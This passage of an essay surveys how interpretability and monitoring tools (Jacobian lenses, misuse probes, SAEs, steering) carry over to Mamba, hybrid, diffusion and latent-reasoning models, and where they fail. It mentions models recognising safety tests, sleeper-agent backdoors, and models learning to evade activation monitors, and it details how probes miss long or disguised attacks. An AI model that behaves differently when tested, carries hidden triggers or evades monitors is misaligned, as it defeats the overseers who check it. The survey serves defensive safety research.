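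word scores = W·J·h

Here W is the model's output matrix, and J describes how a small change to the activation h changes the final activation at the current and later tokens, averaged over a thousand prompts. The highest-scoring words are those the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

When the Anthropic researchers used the lens in safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" scored highly in some evaluations, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not otherwise appeared. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". But the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the basic method only detects concepts that a single token can express.

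Averaging across contexts can also hide a concept. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score for "trick" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, while a push along another direction always raises it by 1. The averages are 0 and 1, so the lens misses the direction with the larger effects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and consistent across contexts. The lens could therefore miss a concept that a model uses differently in different situations.

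Ostrow and colleagues also computed the lens for a Bayes filter, a formula that updates probabilities after each token, so the method works without attention. It still requires outputs that people can interpret. For the maze agent, the same calculation would show which activations make "left" more likely, but it wouldn't distinguish cheese on the left from an open path on the left. To help interpret a steering direction, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks words by how closely their lens vectors match the direction, which requires a vocabulary.

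Other tools use a language model to interpret activations. Barez and colleagues cover Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to explain its activations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model for the task. In principle, the activations could come from any network. But to interpret a maze agent's activations, someone would have to train the language model on examples that pair them with text.

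### Substitutes for attention

Mamba has no attention links to cut, but its memory update allows a substitute, because the memory is linear once the model has computed its gates. For one entry of the memory, the contribution of token s to the output at a later token t is

C(t) · A(t) · … · A(s+1) · B(s) · x(s)

If token s writes with strength B = 0.5, the memory keeps 0.9 and then 0.8 of its content, and the later token reads with strength C = 2, then token s contributes 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.72 times x(s). Mohan and colleagues used a related calculation to build an attention-style matrix for Mamba. A researcher could in principle subtract this amount at only one later token. The edit would be less precise than in a transformer, because Mamba's convolution has already mixed x(s) with neighbouring tokens.

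Circuit tracing could use the same idea. The method replaces feed-forward layers with transcoders and calculates how much each feature contributes to later ones. Suppose a feature with activity 2 writes along d, and a later feature reads along e, with d·e = 0.5. The residual stream carries the first feature's output directly to the second, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the features are at different tokens, the contribution also depends on the attention weights, which researchers hold fixed during tracing. In Mamba, the product of the A terms could replace those weights. Researchers would still have to build this version and check that its circuits predict the effects of edits.

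### How reliable are probes in transformers?

If a tool is unreliable in transformers, getting it to run on Mamba won't make it reliable. Probes for misuse have the strongest record, since developers have used them on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the research behind probes now used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

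A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, which fails on long inputs. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 80) / 100 = 1.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.98, and the probe misses the attack. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

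| Classifier | False alarms, short requests | False alarms, long requests | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
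| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe performs almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on most of these tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its attention mechanism is part of the probe itself, so a team could train the same design on Mamba's activations.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short requests are attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A probe therefore works better as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of requests the probe was least sure about. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

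Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. It used about a fortieth as much compute as running a single large classifier on every exchange. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it isn't exactly a false-alarm rate, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

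The evidence on deception by the model itself is weaker. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used activations to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, but these researchers knew what behavior they had planted. A model could also adapt to the probes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) cites a study of language models that learn to evade activation monitors they haven't encountered before.

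Small tests can make a probe look better than it is. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained a linear probe to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 others, using activations with about 4,096 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few prompts, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups. The paper therefore also trained control probes on neutral pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If the control probes are just as accurate, the first probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model has a special representation of political sensitivity.

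An accurate probe may also be no help in correcting a model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations, but steering with them did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output was at least as good a detector as the probe. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could flag a hallucination before the model had written anything.

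### Can an SAE clear a model?

The deployed Google and Anthropic probes read activations directly, without an SAE. An SAE is more useful in an audit, when investigators don't know what to look for. But its features can change from one training run to the next, as Fel and colleagues found with a vision transformer. An auditor should train several SAEs and be cautious about a feature that appears in only one.

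A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. An SAE or a set of transcoders is a simplified copy of part of the model, and Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output by different internal methods. If auditors find no deception circuit in the copy, the original may still have one. Whatever the architecture, an SAE can therefore suggest a problem for investigators to test, but it can't show that a model is safe.

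### Hybrid recurrent models

A hybrid model keeps the residual stream and the output vocabulary, so most tools in the table need to be refitted but not redesigned. Yap has trained SAEs, probes and steering vectors on a Qwen3.5 hybrid, and *U-Space* uses Jacobian lenses that other researchers released for the Qwen3.5 family.

The gaps in these tools' coverage are inside the recurrent layers. In the model Yap studied, only one layer in four uses attention, so editing every attention head would still miss three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens. Probes on the residual stream can also miss information in the recurrent memory, as Wang and Reid found in Mamba. WriteSAE reads that memory directly, but it failed in most of the models Young tested.

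Yap's model is also a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Barez and colleagues explain that an edit at one layer can change which experts the later layers use. If the output changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the edited information affected it directly or by changing the choice of experts. Ordinary transformers with experts have this problem too, so replacing attention isn't the only change that makes causal tests harder.

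### Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, working on the whole passage at once. It may still use a transformer, but its activations depend on how much of the text it has filled in. Researchers therefore have to choose the positions and steps at which to read the activations.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained SAEs on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with one set for masked positions and another for visible ones. They steered the models by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 steps, then scored the text on how much of the target concept appeared and how fluent it remained. At the deepest layer tested, Dream scored up to 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model that writes from left to right. At one middle layer, Qwen scored higher, with 0.14 against Dream's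 0.11. The comparison may favour diffusion because the feature's direction is added to every position in Dream 30 times.

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied four diffusion models and found, however, that steering equally hard at every step damages the text. In MDLM, a small model, the features for a passage's topic were half formed after 2% of the generation process, and those for sentiment after 23%. In Dream, all the tracked features formed in the last quarter. Steering at the wrong time harms the text and has little effect on the concept.

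They derive the best strength for each step in a simplified setting:

a(t) ∝ s(t) / c(t)

Here s(t) is how far a small push moves the concept at step t, and c(t) is how quickly damage grows with the square of the push. Suppose a push of 1 moves the concept by 3 at the first step and by 1 at the second, with equal damage. A push of 1 at each step moves it by 4 in total. Pushes of 1.34 and then 0.45 do the same damage, since their squares also add up to about 2, but move the concept by 4.47. In experiments on seven steering tasks, schedules based on when features formed balanced control and text quality better than uniform ones.

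Zhou and colleagues also argue that the training objective affects a model's features more than its architecture does. MDLM and another model, SEDD, have the same architecture and training data but different losses, and their features had an average similarity of only 0.08. MDLM and the much larger Dream, which share a type of loss, scored 0.23. But separately trained networks can store the same concept along different directions, so comparing two models that differ only in random seed would help show how much the loss matters.

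Some safety tools also rely on the model writing its reply in order. *EmoRSS* (2026) finds a refusal direction by reading the activation just before the model writes the first token of its reply. A diffusion model has no such moment, because it works on the whole reply at once. The Jacobian lens would need a new definition too, because it averages effects on the current and later tokens, and a change at one position in a diffusion model can also affect earlier tokens. A team could fit both tools at chosen denoising steps, but would have to find out which steps matter for refusal or deception.

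### Models that reason in latent vectors

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor the text for signs of harmful plans. A latent-reasoning model instead feeds its last activation back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. The network can be an ordinary transformer, so every tool in the table still runs, but developers have no written reasoning to monitor.

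Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether a lens could recover a model's latent reasoning. They studied two methods, Coconut and CODI, on models with up to about a billion parameters. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lens's top words for three of Coconut's latent vectors were "30", "40" and "70", the two subtotals and the answer. The lens recovered a full correct solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models got right, depending on the model.

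That success may depend on training. Both methods train the model on written solutions and take the latent vectors from the final layer, where the output matrix normally applies. If a model learned latent reasoning only from rewards for correct answers, its steps might not stay close to words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover reasoning without knowing the solution in advance. They could find and verify a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, although wrong answers are often the most important ones for a monitor to explain.

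A readable vector may also have no effect on the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with a control model that used learned placeholder tokens instead of latent vectors. The same lens found intermediate results in the control more often overall than in CODI. Finding "30" and "40" therefore doesn't prove that the model reasoned in latent vectors.

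Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps. Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. On a task of following links in a graph, Coconut's accuracy only fell from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at 80.0%. So the models used the vectors for arithmetic but didn't need them for the graph task.

This dependence on the task may explain why other studies disagree. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's latent vectors hardly changed its behaviour and called them placeholders. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reported that editing latent vectors along probe directions improved reasoning, and extended its tests to models with up to 8 billion parameters. A safety team should check that a model needs its latent vectors for a task before treating them as a record of how it did that task.

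### Re-fitting a tool or losing it

The results on hybrids and diffusion models support the view that adapting probes, SAEs and steering vectors to a new architecture mainly requires collecting new activations and refitting the tools. A team may even be able to map some tools across from an older model.

Re-fitting the tools takes less work than validating them again. The linear probe that missed 99.1% of long attacks was running on the same model as before, with only longer inputs. A new architecture could change the activations more than that. A safety team would have to measure false alarms and missed attacks again, choose new thresholds, and look for new blind spots, such as the recurrent memory.

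The opposite view is that a new architecture could remove tools that a safety argument depends on. This is most convincing for latent reasoning. If a developer justifies deploying a model by having people or classifiers read its reasoning, a lens that recovers most correct solutions in small models is a poor replacement. Arguments based on attention edits or circuit tracing would also fail until someone had tested substitutes. An argument that a model is safe because an SAE found no deception would be less affected, since it was already weak for transformers.

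I think the first view is right about most of the tools, and the second is right about some of the arguments built on them. Developers can find out which view applies before they commit to a design by training a small version of the new model and a transformer on the same data. They could then run the same tests on both, including long and disguised attacks, and compare how many attacks each model's tools miss.
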